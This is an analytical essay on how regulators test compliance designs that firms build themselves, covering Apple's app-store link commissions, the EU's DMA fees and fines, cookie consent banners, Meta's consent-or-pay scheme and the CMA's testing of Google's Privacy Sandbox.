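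Smith suggested that the district judge could set a fee covering the costs genuinely necessary to coordinate the links, plus something for the intellectual property that linked purchases use directly. In Smith's view, the judge should reduce the amount for intellectual property to reflect that most of it already supports purchases inside apps. Smith added that the judge could hear experts or appoint a technical committee, and that Apple should charge nothing until the court has approved a fee.

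Barring Apple from charging a commission until the court approves one would reverse its incentive to delay. Under the 2024 rules, Apple kept collecting its commission while the litigation continued, whereas with the bar it would lose money every month until the court approved a fee. This would still not compensate Epic for the sales it had already lost. The district court's six restrictions did not do so, and the appeals court doubted that any sanction could, because nobody can count the customers who would have followed better links.

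### Security and property

Apple said it had adopted its link restrictions to protect users' privacy and security. This concern has some basis, because a customer who leaves the app enters their card details on a website that Apple does not run, and cannot ask Apple for a refund if something goes wrong. Apple also has people review apps for fraud and intrusions on privacy, and a dishonest developer could use a link to avoid some of that review. The courts accepted that customers should know they are leaving the app, and let Apple tell them so in neutral terms.

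They did not accept the rest, largely because Apple took fewer precautions where it had no commission to lose. It let apps use links with automatic login for other purposes, although it said such links could leak private information. It showed no warning when an app selling physical goods sent customers to an outside payment service. One of Apple's witnesses could think of no reason for the invisible button except to stifle competition.

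Comparisons like these let a regulator test a security argument without having to judge the technology. If a link is dangerous when it leads to a cheaper subscription, it should be about as dangerous when it leads to something Apple does not sell. The test is not conclusive, since fraud might be more common with some kinds of purchase, but the regulator can then expect the firm to produce evidence of that.

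Apple's property argument is stronger. Developers build their apps with Apple's software and reach customers through its store. If Apple took no commission on sales made through links, a developer could give its app away, sell everything through a link and pay Apple almost nothing. The appeals court agreed that Apple deserves some compensation and, partly for that reason, sent the case back to the district judge.

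Apple also argued that a ban on commissions amounted to taking its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. Smith rejected this argument because Apple still earns money from selling iPhones and from purchases inside apps. He added that Apple could not have expected commissions on linked purchases when it built its system, because it did not allow them. This second reason is less convincing. Apple banned links partly to protect its commission on the sales they would divert, so it did expect to be paid for those sales.

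The opinion is not entirely clear about whether Apple may charge for security. The court gives a reasonable fee "to ensure security and privacy for users" as an example of a charge that might be lawful. But in its later advice to the district judge, it recommends that Apple receive no commission for the security and privacy features it offers to external links.

### Can a court punish a firm for defying an order's spirit?

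The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, but only on the question about an order's "spirit". It declined to consider whether the order should protect developers other than Epic, so that part of the appeals court's ruling stands. The appeals court had reasoned that Epic also runs a games store, which loses customers if other developers cannot link to it.

Apple's argument about fair warning draws on a federal rule that an injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. In its reply brief, Apple (2026) also relied on the Boston federal appeals court's rule, which allows a finding of contempt only if an order "clearly and unambiguously" forbids the precise conduct. According to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026), Apple argued that three other appeals courts also look only at an order's text.

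The December ruling partly supports Apple. It accepts that the order allows some commissions and forbids only "prohibitive" ones, but it does not say at what percentage a commission becomes prohibitive. A firm that sincerely wanted to charge a lawful fee could not have found that limit in the order. The US government has also moved towards Apple's view of the law, but not its view of the outcome. AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026) reports that the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, took neither side but criticised the "spirit" standard.

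Epic's case is that a firm that designs its own compliance can always find something the order failed to mention. Apple could not forbid links, so it charged a commission high enough to make them pointless. The appeals court compared this commission to a tax that Maryland imposed on the Bank of the United States. The Supreme Court struck down that tax in 1819, reasoning that the power to tax involves the power to destroy.

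The appeals court also relied on a 1949 Supreme Court decision, *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper*, which held that a firm can be in contempt even if the court had not banned its particular scheme, and that a firm that takes a calculated risk bears the burden of any uncertainty in the order. This seems fair in Apple's case, because the company could have asked the judge whether a 27% commission was acceptable before charging it. The rule would be harsher on a firm that asked and received no useful answer, which is what gatekeepers say has happened to them under the DMA.

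Apple may still lose in part even if it wins on this question. The appeals court found that two of the link restrictions broke the plain words of the order. The order required Apple to allow "buttons", and an invisible button does not meet that requirement. It also required Apple to allow "other calls to action" besides buttons and links, but the five templates allowed none. Epic argues that the finding about the commission also rests on the order's text, because the appeals court read "prohibit" broadly. Apple disputes that reading, and the Supreme Court could decide the case on that point without saying much about an order's spirit.

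The Supreme Court is due to hear oral argument on 11 January 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026). The district court refused to pause its part of the case until the Supreme Court rules. The Supreme Court then issued a brief stay, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*, but AppleInsider's *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027* (2026) described the lower-court fight as continuing in November.

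### A fee for every installation in the EU

The DMA requires more of Apple than the American order did. Since March 2024, Apple has had to let developers tell EU customers about offers outside the App Store, and let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from other stores. Apple may still take proportionate steps to protect the phone's security, and it checks apps from other stores for malware.

Developers could keep Apple's old terms, which did not let them distribute apps outside the App Store, or accept new ones, which lowered the top commission from 30% to 17% but added a "Core Technology Fee". The fee was €0.50 for each customer's first installation or update of an app in a 12-month period, after the first million.

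A free app with two million installations would owe €500,000 a year:

(2,000,000 − 1,000,000) × €0.50 = €500,000

For an app that makes money, the lower commission could offset the fee. Saving 13 cents on each euro of sales, an app with two million installations would need about €3.85 million in annual sales, or roughly €1.92 per installation, to recover €500,000. An app with a few high-spending customers could gain from the new terms, but one that millions of people use and few pay for would lose heavily. A new app store most needs such popular apps to attract customers, so the fee discouraged the developers whose move would have mattered most.

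Apple can defend the per-installation fee on much the same grounds as its American commission. A free app with millions of users relies on Apple's technology as much as a paid one does, and the fee recovers some of the cost even from apps that sell nothing. But free apps paid no commission under the old terms, and Apple began charging for installations only when developers gained the right to distribute their apps elsewhere.

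In May 2024, Apple responded to criticism by exempting developers with no revenue from the fee and giving small businesses three years before they had to pay it in full. A student whose free app became unexpectedly popular no longer risked a bill of half a million euros, but a large company with a free app could still face one.

In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million over its steering restrictions. It found that they kept developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers, and that Apple had not shown them to be necessary and proportionate. The fine came about 13 months after the duty to allow steering took effect, and equals around €37 million a month. The Commission told Apple to remove the restrictions within 60 days or risk periodic penalties.

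Apple announced new terms as the deadline expired. It gave developers much more freedom in how they presented links, and replaced its earlier charges on steered sales with several smaller ones that could together reach 20%. It also planned to replace the installation fee with a 5% commission on digital sales, which would remove the charge on free apps that sell nothing. Apple still appealed the fine, and accused the Commission of going beyond what the law requires.

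A developer that pays charges of 20% on a €10 sale keeps €8.00 before paying a card processor, compared with €7.00 inside the store under the old terms. Developers in the EU could therefore save money by using a link, which the 27% commission in the United States had made almost impossible. The April 2025 order in the United States helped developers more, and almost immediately, because the judge set the commission at zero and Apple had no new charge to design. But the appeals court found that setting it at zero went too far. The European Commission let Apple set the price and got a smaller reduction.

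Apple changed its EU terms again in October 2026, more than two and a half years after the DMA's duties first applied to it.

### The UK accepts promises

The United Kingdom could have settled part of this dispute earlier. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was investigating Google's Play Store, which required many developers to use Google's payment system. Google offered to let these developers use their own payment systems. It would cut its commission by four percentage points for those who did, or by three for those who also kept Google's system as an option.

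This offer was close to what Apple had done in the Netherlands. A four-point cut in commission saves the developer 40p on a £10 sale, and the developer has to use that to pay another company to process the payment. Developers told the CMA that the offer would not solve the problem. In August 2024 the CMA rejected it. The CMA also closed the case, along with a similar one against Apple, because it expected to have stronger powers under a new law. Consulting developers had again exposed a weak design before it became binding, but they had to keep waiting for a better one.

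The CMA got those powers in 2025, and that October it designated Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms. This allowed it to impose legally binding requirements on how they run their app stores, and to order them to test a design. In February 2026 it chose instead to accept voluntary commitments from both companies, to apply from April. They promised to review and rank apps fairly and transparently, and not to misuse information developers give them during review. Apple also promised a clearer process for developers who want their apps to work with iPhone features.

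The CMA chose commitments mainly because they were faster. They could start within weeks, while a formal requirement needs an investigation and a consultation, and the companies may challenge it in court. The CMA also kept the option of imposing requirements if the companies failed to meet their commitments. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended holding much the same threat in reserve.

Critics objected that the commitments are not legally binding, so the CMA cannot fine a company for breaking one. If Apple or Google fell short, the CMA would have to impose a requirement and could fine the company only for breaking that, which would lose some of the time the commitments had saved. The commitments also leave out commissions, where the companies have most to lose.

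The choice is easier to defend for app review than it would have been for commissions. A regulator can check a commission with simple arithmetic, but it would struggle to write detailed rules for reviewing every kind of app, and the companies know far more about fraud in their stores. Fair reviews should also cost them less than lower commissions would, so they have less reason to resist, except when an app competes with one of their own.

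The CMA planned to monitor the commitments by collecting figures such as how long reviews take, how many apps the companies reject and what happens to complaints. These figures can show whether developers are getting faster answers. They are less useful for judging fairness, because a rejection counts the same whether the app was a scam or a promising competitor. To distinguish between the two, the CMA would need to look at individual rejections, especially of apps that compete with Apple's or Google's own.

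## Do consent flows designed by firms give people a real choice?

In privacy law, a firm's compliance often consists entirely of a consent screen. A website that wants to track its visitors has to ask them first, and it writes the question, designs the buttons and keeps the record of the answer. Researchers have found that the design strongly affects how many people agree. Refusing has become easier since 2018, and fines probably helped, but many sites still make it harder than accepting, and some track people even after they refuse.

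### What counts as consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires websites to get consent before storing cookies that aren't needed to provide what the visitor asked for. Cookies are small files that let a site, or an advertising company working with it, recognise a browser it has seen before.

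Some designs clearly fail the legal test for consent. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice ruled that leaving a box ticked does not count as consent if the firm ticked it in advance, because the person may never have noticed it. But the law mostly defines what counts as a valid answer, and has few rules about how the screen is designed. Suppose a banner has a large green "Accept all" button and a small grey link to "Manage options", so that agreeing takes one click and refusing takes perhaps three. The firm can still argue that the banner meets the definition of consent, because it explains the cookies, waits for a deliberate click and lets people refuse.

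The GDPR does not explicitly require that refusing consent in the first place be as easy as giving it. The French regulator, CNIL, reads that requirement into the condition that consent be "freely given". *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators disagree on whether the accept and reject buttons must appear on the same screen, and that Italy's guidelines discourage giving them equal treatment.

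### How a click becomes a signal

Many websites buy their consent flow, the sequence of screens used to ask for permission, from a consent management platform, a company that supplies banners and stores visitors' answers. The platform must also send each visitor's decision to dozens or hundreds of advertising companies. In 2018, IAB Europe, an association of those companies, published a common format for doing this, called the Transparency and Consent Framework.

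The framework has a fixed list of purposes, such as measuring advertisements or building a profile of the visitor, and a register of companies known as vendors. When someone clicks on the banner, the platform records a yes or no for each purpose and for each vendor. If a person allows measurement but refuses profiling, the platform records a 1 for measurement and a 0 for profiling. It encodes all the entries as a line of text, the TC String, and normally stores it in the browser.

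Vendors with code on the page can then read the string. If the site auctions its advertising space, the request it sends to potential bidders contains a copy. Each vendor is supposed to look up its own entry and act on it, but nothing in the string prevents a vendor from ignoring a 0. IAB Europe can suspend vendors that break its rules, but only after somebody notices the violation.

The industry designed both the mechanism for obtaining consent and the proof that a firm had obtained it. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority, which took the case because IAB Europe is based in Brussels, found that the framework broke the GDPR. It considered the string to be personal data and held IAB Europe jointly responsible for it. It also found the information on the banners too vague for people to understand what they were agreeing to. The regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave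 it two months to propose its own plan for fixing the framework. It approved the plan in January 2023.

IAB Europe appealed, and the Brussels Market Court asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance. In March 2024 the Court of Justice agreed that the string is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an internet address. It also agreed that IAB Europe can share responsibility for recording people's preferences, but is not automatically responsible for what vendors do with the data afterwards. In May 2025 the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, but reached most of the same conclusions and kept the fine. It rejected the claim that IAB Europe was also responsible for the advertising auctions.

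Both sides could call this a victory. The organization that wrote the industry standard is now responsible for the consent record, and could not avoid this by saying that it only wrote the rules. But a regulator still has to investigate the companies to find out whether they obey the record.

### What the design does to the answer

The best-known early experiments ran from 2018 to 2020, when consent banners were new and mostly poor. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) examined 1,000 popular EU websites and found that only 3.2% offered a simple choice between accepting and refusing, while 68% offered only a button to confirm and 27.8% offered nothing to click.

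Utz and colleagues then ran three experiments on a German shopping site, showing different versions of the banner to more than 80,000 real visitors. Visitors were most likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen, a result that *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023) also cites. More people accepted tracking when they had two buttons than when they had to approve each category or company separately. Highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance raised acceptance considerably. If visitors had to tick every box themselves, they calculated, fewer than 0.1% would agree to all the tracking. That figure is low partly because many people ignored the banner altogether. But the same inattention counts as agreement when the boxes start out ticked, which is a good reason to doubt high consent rates.

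Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, had 40 people browse the web with various consent pop-ups. Moving the refuse button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the first effect is large, and websites can easily hide a button. They also examined 680 British websites that used the five most popular consent platforms. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: they counted only a clear action as consent, made refusing as easy as accepting, and had no pre-ticked boxes.

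In both experiments, the banners at least recorded what people clicked. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, tested whether banners on real websites do the same. They searched 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 that used IAB Europe's framework. On 141 of these, the banner stored a "yes" before the visitor did anything. They tested 560 sites more closely, and 27 stored a "yes" even after the visitor refused. An auditor who looked only at the stored record would have concluded that these visitors had consented.

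### Has refusing become easier?

Dimova and colleagues tracked the same websites over six years by replaying archived copies of their pages. Of the 2,479 sites in 30 countries that showed a consent banner throughout, 73 (2.9%) let visitors both accept and refuse in September 2018, and 760 (30.7%) did in September 2024. The archives missed about half of all banners, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both come from the same method and the increase is too large to dismiss.

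Other recent audits measured different things:

| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* | 254,148 websites in 31 countries | 67% had a consent screen, and 15% of those screens met minimum requirements |
| Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back* | Websites crawled in 2025, including 838 EU banners | In the EU, refusing took more effort than accepting on 61% |
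| Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* | 1,058 notices seen from the UK in May 2026 | 33% had no direct way to refuse, and another 17% played it down visually |

The results differ mainly because the studies used different tests. Dimova and colleagues counted a refuse option on any screen of the banner, while the audit of 31 countries required several conditions to be met at once. *Senseful Consense* (2026) reports that, in a 2021 review of leading German websites, 86% of those with a refuse button still used visual cues to push people towards accepting.

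France provides the best evidence that enforcement works. At the end of 2021, CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their banners made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Dimova and colleagues found that 16% more French sites offered a way to refuse by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. The second rise followed Google's announcement in April that it would redesign its banner, which it did across the EU. CNIL's 2020 recommendations on cookies and the end of its grace period in March 2021 had no comparable effect.

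One of the researchers works at CNIL, and the French sample contained only 81 sites, 34 of which (42%) had a refuse button by the end. Refuse buttons also spread in other countries in 2022. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cookie cases, and Denmark had the highest share, 61%, with no recorded fines. Across 23 countries, refuse buttons correlated more strongly with having official guidelines (0.62) than with the number of cases (0.42). Both correlations may arise because countries that take privacy seriously are more likely to issue guidelines, bring cases and have sites with refuse buttons.

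Even so, French websites changed soon after the fines but not after the guidelines, so enforcement probably did make refusal easier there. Similarly, *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) tracked 2,400 websites in several regions for nine months and found that "reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common after enforcement actions.

Pressure other than fines can also work. In May 2021, before going to regulators, the Austrian privacy group noyb sent complaints to more than 500 websites that used banners from OneTrust, a large consent platform. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed their problems. The website owners made these changes, while the platforms did much less. In 2024, 55% of websites using the platform Cookiebot offered a way to refuse, compared with 13% of those using Cookies Consent. Some platforms also help customers test which banner gets the most people to agree. A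 regulator could reach thousands of websites by correcting one platform's standard design, but most cases have been against the websites.

For the choice to be real, websites also have to honor a refusal. Singh and colleagues found that 58% of the websites they checked for this still set cookies from other companies after a visitor opted out. Some of these cookies may be harmless, but advertising trackers dominated. Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite an earlier crawl of 97,000 EU websites, in which 65% of those with a refuse option placed advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal. Banners do hold back some tracking, though. On the sites Clarke and Mehrnezhad visited, tracker activity rose about fivefold once they accepted cookies.

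They also tested the notices with a screen reader, software that reads pages aloud to blind people. It could read 95% of them, but announced only 39% as soon as the page loaded. A blind visitor could miss the rest, or reach them only after going through much of the page.

About half the websites the researchers reached had no cookie notice. They count this as a violation, though a site that sets only essential cookies does not need to ask for consent. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) suggests that many sites without a notice do track people. Among 525 websites popular in many countries, those without a notice connected to 9.6 trackers on average, compared with 7.6 for those with one. In most of the lists of nationally popular sites, however, the sites with a notice connected to more trackers.

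### Meta's "consent or pay"

Some websites charge people who refuse to be profiled. Singh and colleagues reproduce a banner from the German magazine *Hörzu* that charged visitors €4 to opt out and otherwise let up to 207 companies profile them. In November 2023, Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to either agree to personalised advertising or pay for a version without ads. The ad-free version cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 a month on a phone, or almost €156 a year. Radic noted that fewer than 1% of users paid.

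Meta had a reasonable legal argument. In July 2023 the EU Court of Justice had ruled that people who refuse Meta's data processing must be able to use an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta took this to mean that a paid alternative could make consent valid. For years, news websites had charged users who refused consent, and some national regulators allowed it.

That judgment concerned the GDPR. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper needs consent to combine personal data from its services, or to use data from other companies for advertising, and must offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to people who refuse. According to Verdict, the European Commission objected that Meta gave users no equivalent service that used less data. An ad-free subscription uses less data for advertising, but it is a different product from a free service with ads, particularly for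 someone who cannot afford it. Meta can reply that the Court also used the word "equivalent" and still allowed a fee. In April 2024, the EU's data protection authorities did not rule out fees, but thought that large platforms would in most cases need to offer more than a choice between paying and full tracking.

The Commission told Meta its preliminary view on 1 July 2024, according to Kontosakou (2025) in *Goodwin Antitrust & Regulatory Shorts*. That November, Meta cut its prices to €5.99 and €7.99 and added a free option with less personalised ads. The threat of a decision produced a bigger change than the €200 million fine of April 2025 did. The fine covered only the earlier version, from March 2024, when the DMA's duties began, until the November change. It came to about €25 million a month, less than Apple paid for its restrictions on app store links.

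The new option was hard to find. Users first chose between paying and seeing ads. Those who picked ads then saw a message that they were "all set", although they had not yet reached the choice between personalised and less personalised ads. According to BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), it is highly likely that the vast majority never reached that choice.

Meta thought it had already done enough, and in its March 2025 compliance report it complained of requests that "go beyond what is written in the law" (quoted by Stieffatre in *Meta and Apple criticise European Commission's approach*, 2025). It planned only limited changes after the fine, and in June the Commission warned it of possible daily penalties, RTÉ reported. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give people an "effective choice" between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing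 less for more limited personalisation. The Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) called this the first such choice on Meta's social networks. Meta would keep the paid version, according to heise online's *DMA*.

BEUC tested the screens when they appeared in January 2026. Meta had removed the "all set" message, which was a real improvement, but several of the old problems remained:

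- The first screen still asked people whether they wanted to pay or see ads. The less personalised option came later.
- Meta carried over each person's previous setting. For most people this was probably personalised ads, so they had to act to change it.
- Ad breaks could interrupt people who chose less personalised ads.
- The text described the benefits of personalised ads but not the tracking behind them.

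The ad breaks are the hardest of these to judge. Meta presumably earns less from less personalised ads, and showing them more forcefully recovers some of that money. BEUC responds that Meta can use less data without interrupting anyone, and that the DMA forbids making the alternative worse. If the breaks are long enough, people who refuse personalised ads lose time instead of money.

BEUC, a consumer campaign group, based its criticism on reading the screens, so it could not say how many people the design misled. Meta could have measured this, but BEUC says the company has provided no proof that it tested the new screens for neutrality. The DMA requires Meta to demonstrate compliance. The Commission welcomed Meta's plan, but that is not a finding that the screens comply. As of March 2026, BEUC was still urging the Commission to impose periodic penalties.

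### Reporting and appeal screens

Meta agreed to more specific changes under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires online platforms to let people report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Unlike an ordinary DMA case, a DSA case can end with binding commitments. The Commission opened its investigation on 30 April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025. It was concerned that reporting took so much effort that people gave up.

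On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's commitments binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) lists the main terms:

| Part of the process | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the reporting tool | 11 to 20 clicks | 2 clicks |
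| Explaining why content is illegal | The user gives a legal explanation | The user can pick a category such as fraud |
| Name and web address | The user enters them | Meta fills them in for people who are logged in |
| Warnings | Messages suggest seeing a lawyer first | Meta removes them |
| Appealing against a decision | No way to attach evidence | A text box and up to three files |

Anyone with an account can check most of these terms, which makes them much easier to enforce than a promise of "effective choice". But they only cover how people submit complaints, so the commitments could fully succeed in getting more people to complain without more of them getting a fair answer. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a text box and an attachment will do much for people whose accounts Meta has wrongly blocked, since Meta may also handle many of the complaints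 automatically. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that it had documented more than 700 reports in Europe in 2026. It wants deadlines for restoring accounts and an explanation from Meta of who will read the evidence.

The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting. Three days after accepting the commitments, it issued a preliminary finding that Meta was failing to protect users from scam advertisements, including by not giving people adequate tools to report them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

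### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple designed a prompt that makes refusing easy. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to show it before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has a short question and two buttons of equal size, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Enough people refused that Meta told investors in February 2022 it expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue that year.

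Apple had a much easier decision than a website designing its own banner, because most of the lost revenue belonged to other companies. Apple's own services did not have to show the prompt because, Apple says, they do not track people across other companies' apps. They do use people's activity within Apple's services to choose ads, and Apple wrote a separate prompt for this with different wording.

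Competition authorities accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to Apple treating other companies' apps differently from its own. The French authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. Apple's prompt did not collect enough information to count as consent under privacy law, so other companies' apps had to show a second screen. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice, though refusing once was enough. For its own apps, Apple asked only once, and at first not at all. The Italian authority fined Apple €98.6 million that December, also because of the double request.

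Having to agree twice is the reverse of the usual problem with cookie banners, and some privacy advocates might see nothing wrong with it. Small publishers that depend on advertising would disagree, because they lose revenue each time someone abandons the second screen. Apple warned in October 2025 that pressure from European regulators might force it to withdraw the prompt, but equal treatment does not require withdrawing it. Apple offered the German competition authority more neutral prompts, with similar wording and design for its own and third-party services, and the authority began consulting other companies on the offer in December 2025.

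## How can a regulator test whether a firm's design works?

A regulator can ask other companies to comment on a design, as the German authority did with Apple's prompts. It can also have the firm try the design on some users and compare the results with those of users who did not get it. The UK's CMA did this with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that Google built to replace the cookies advertisers use to follow people from site to site. In the tests, websites earned much less with the tools than with cookies. Google dropped its plan before the CMA had to rule on it.

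### What Google wanted to replace

A first-party cookie comes from the website a person is visiting. A third-party cookie comes from another company that supplies part of the page, often an advertisement. Suppose a shoe shop and a newspaper both carry code from the same advertising company. When someone looks at a pair of boots on the shop's site, the company stores a cookie in their browser. When that browser later opens the newspaper's site, it sends the cookie back to the company, which can then show an ad for the boots. The cookie also helps the company learn whether the ad led to a sale, which the industry calls a conversion.

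In January 2020 Google announced that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. A set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox would do some of the same jobs inside the browser, without letting advertisers track people across sites. Topics gave advertisers a person's broad interests. Protected Audience ran advertising auctions on the person's own device, so that a shop could still advertise to people who had visited its site. Attribution Reporting gave advertisers figures for how many sales followed their ads, with random noise added.

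The plan promised more privacy, but Google also sells advertising, and its competitors depended on the cookies it would remove. The CMA (2025) had three concerns:

- Competitors would lose much of their ability to track users, while Google kept its own.
- Google could favour its own advertising business, because important parts of the trade would move into Chrome, where outsiders could not examine them.
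- People using Chrome would not get enough choice about how advertisers used their data.

Other companies also had little confidence in Google's assurances. They did not know how Google would choose between possible designs, or what evidence it had that the designs worked.

In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Google agreed to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in the design, and not discriminate against competitors. It also agreed to restrict its own use of data for advertising once the cookies were gone. Google still designed the tools, but it had to test them in agreement with the CMA, and the CMA would assess them itself during a standstill period before Google removed the cookies.

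### Three groups of browsers

The CMA's *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2022) proposed comparing three groups. From January 2024, Chrome randomly assigned a small share of browsers to them:

| Group | Share of Chrome traffic | Third-party cookies | Google's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies kept | 1% | Yes | Not used to choose ads |
| Cookies removed | 0.25% | No | No |
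| Cookies replaced | 0.75% | No | Yes |

The gap between the "cookies kept" and "cookies removed" groups is the loss from removing cookies without replacing them. The gap between "cookies removed" and "cookies replaced" is what Google's tools contribute. The gap between "cookies kept" and "cookies replaced" is the overall effect of Google's plan.

The results would be hard to interpret without the small group that has neither cookies nor tools. Suppose websites earn 20% less with the tools than with cookies. If they would also earn 20% less with neither, the tools are useless. If they would earn 60% less with neither, the tools recover two thirds of the lost revenue.

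The CMA did not treat either comparison group as a forecast. Some uses of cookies might be unlawful, so the old system was not necessarily worth preserving. If Google had removed cookies without offering a replacement, other companies would presumably have developed their own.

Chrome also labelled a larger group, 7.5% of traffic, in which cookies still worked but companies taking part in the test agreed not to use them. Companies outside the test could use them to learn more about each user and outbid the participants, which would make the loss of cookies look worse than it was. In *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2023), the CMA therefore told testers that it would probably give more weight to results from browsers where Chrome had blocked the cookies.

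Everyone bidding for an ad could see which group the browser belonged to. In a drug trial this would be a serious flaw, because people who know who is getting the drug may behave differently. The CMA accepted it because bidders had to know which technology to use.

### The same tools, different verdicts

Google published its first results on 22 July 2024. For advertisers, *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024) reported a "97% recovery" in conversions per dollar on Google Ads, and 95% on Display & Video 360, Google's tool for larger advertisers. Both figures covered only conversion-focused campaigns.

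For publishers, the websites that carry the ads, Google (2024) reported the following changes in revenue compared with cookies:

| Google service | Cookies removed | Cookies replaced with Google's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ad Manager | −34% | −20% |
| AdSense | −21% | −18% |

So advertisers got nearly the same value for money, while publishers lost about a fifth of their revenue. For example, suppose an advertiser spends $100 and makes ten sales. The ads then become less effective, so it spends $80 and makes eight. Its conversions per dollar have not changed, but publishers receive $20 less.

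The word "recovery" adds to the confusion. Google's 97% means that conversions per dollar were 97% as high as with cookies. It does not mean that the tools recovered 97% of what advertisers would have lost. To calculate that share, take the loss without the tools, subtract the loss with them, and divide by the loss without them. For publishers using Ad Manager:

(34 − 20) ÷ 34 = 41%

For AdSense the answer is 3 ÷ 21, or 14%.

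The same calculation makes the advertisers' result look much less impressive. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) found that the tools added about two percentage points to conversions per dollar in these campaigns on Google Ads. Without the tools, the figure would have been about 95% of its level with cookies, rather than 97%. The tools therefore recovered two of the five points lost, or roughly 40%, although the numbers are too small and rounded for a precise estimate.

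The result also depends on which campaigns are included. On Display & Video 360, conversions per dollar fell by 5% in campaigns focused on conversions, but by 32% across all campaigns.

Some of Google Ad Manager's gain in revenue may have come from publishers selling through Google instead of through a competitor. The service sold about 8% more ads in the group with Google's tools than in the group with cookies, and Google ran its test before most competitors had begun using the tools. The CMA calculated that, measured by revenue per ad shown, the tools recovered only around 11% of the loss in Google's data.

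### What other testers found

The advertising company Criteo ran its own test for eight weeks in spring 2024, covering most of its 18,000 advertisers and 1,200 publishers. Criteo has a large business in retargeting, which means showing ads to people who have already visited a shop's website. In *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements*, Criteo concluded that publishers would lose 60% of their Chrome revenue on average. Google Ad Manager's share of spending rose from 23% to 83%, and the typical ad took more than twice as long to appear.

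Marketing Brew's *Google's Privacy Sandbox isn't ready for prime time* (2024) reported Google's reply that nobody could predict publishers' results from a single buying platform. This objection is fair because retargeting relies on cookies more than most advertising does, and in Google's own test, spending on retargeting campaigns fell by about half. Criteo also had an interest in keeping cookies.

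But Criteo's method was better than most. Some advertising exchanges did not pass on the labels that identified each browser's group, and more labels went missing for browsers with cookies than for browsers with Google's tools. Criteo estimated that a tester who ignored this could overstate publishers' revenue with the tools by around 50%. It corrected for the problem, and the CMA gave its results consistent weight. The finding that Google's market share jumped is less reliable. Few other exchanges were ready to use the tools, and the CMA thought such a large increase was unlikely if more joined.

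Three researchers at Boston University worked with companies on both sides of the ad market to test the tools. Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu (2024), in *Privacy-Enhanced versus Traditional Retargeting*, studied more than 2,000 advertisers and found that the tools recovered 46% of the clicks lost without cookies. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025), in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, studied over 5,000 publishers and found that removing cookies cut their revenue by 29.1%. The tools recovered only 4.2% of that loss, or a little over one percentage point.

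| Tester | Measure | Level with the tools (cookies = 100%) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Conversions per dollar on Google Ads, conversion-focused campaigns | 97% | About 40% |
| Google | Publisher revenue on Ad Manager | 80% | 41% |
| Google | Publisher revenue on AdSense | 82% | 14% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Clicks on retargeted ads | About 50% | 46% |
| Gu and colleagues | Publisher revenue | About 72% | 4% |

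The figure in the last row is very low partly because ads took longer to load with Google's tools, and some people left the page before seeing them. A tester who divides revenue by the number of ads that appeared will miss this loss. The researchers adjusted for it, and without that adjustment their estimate was similar to the one the CMA derived from Google's data.

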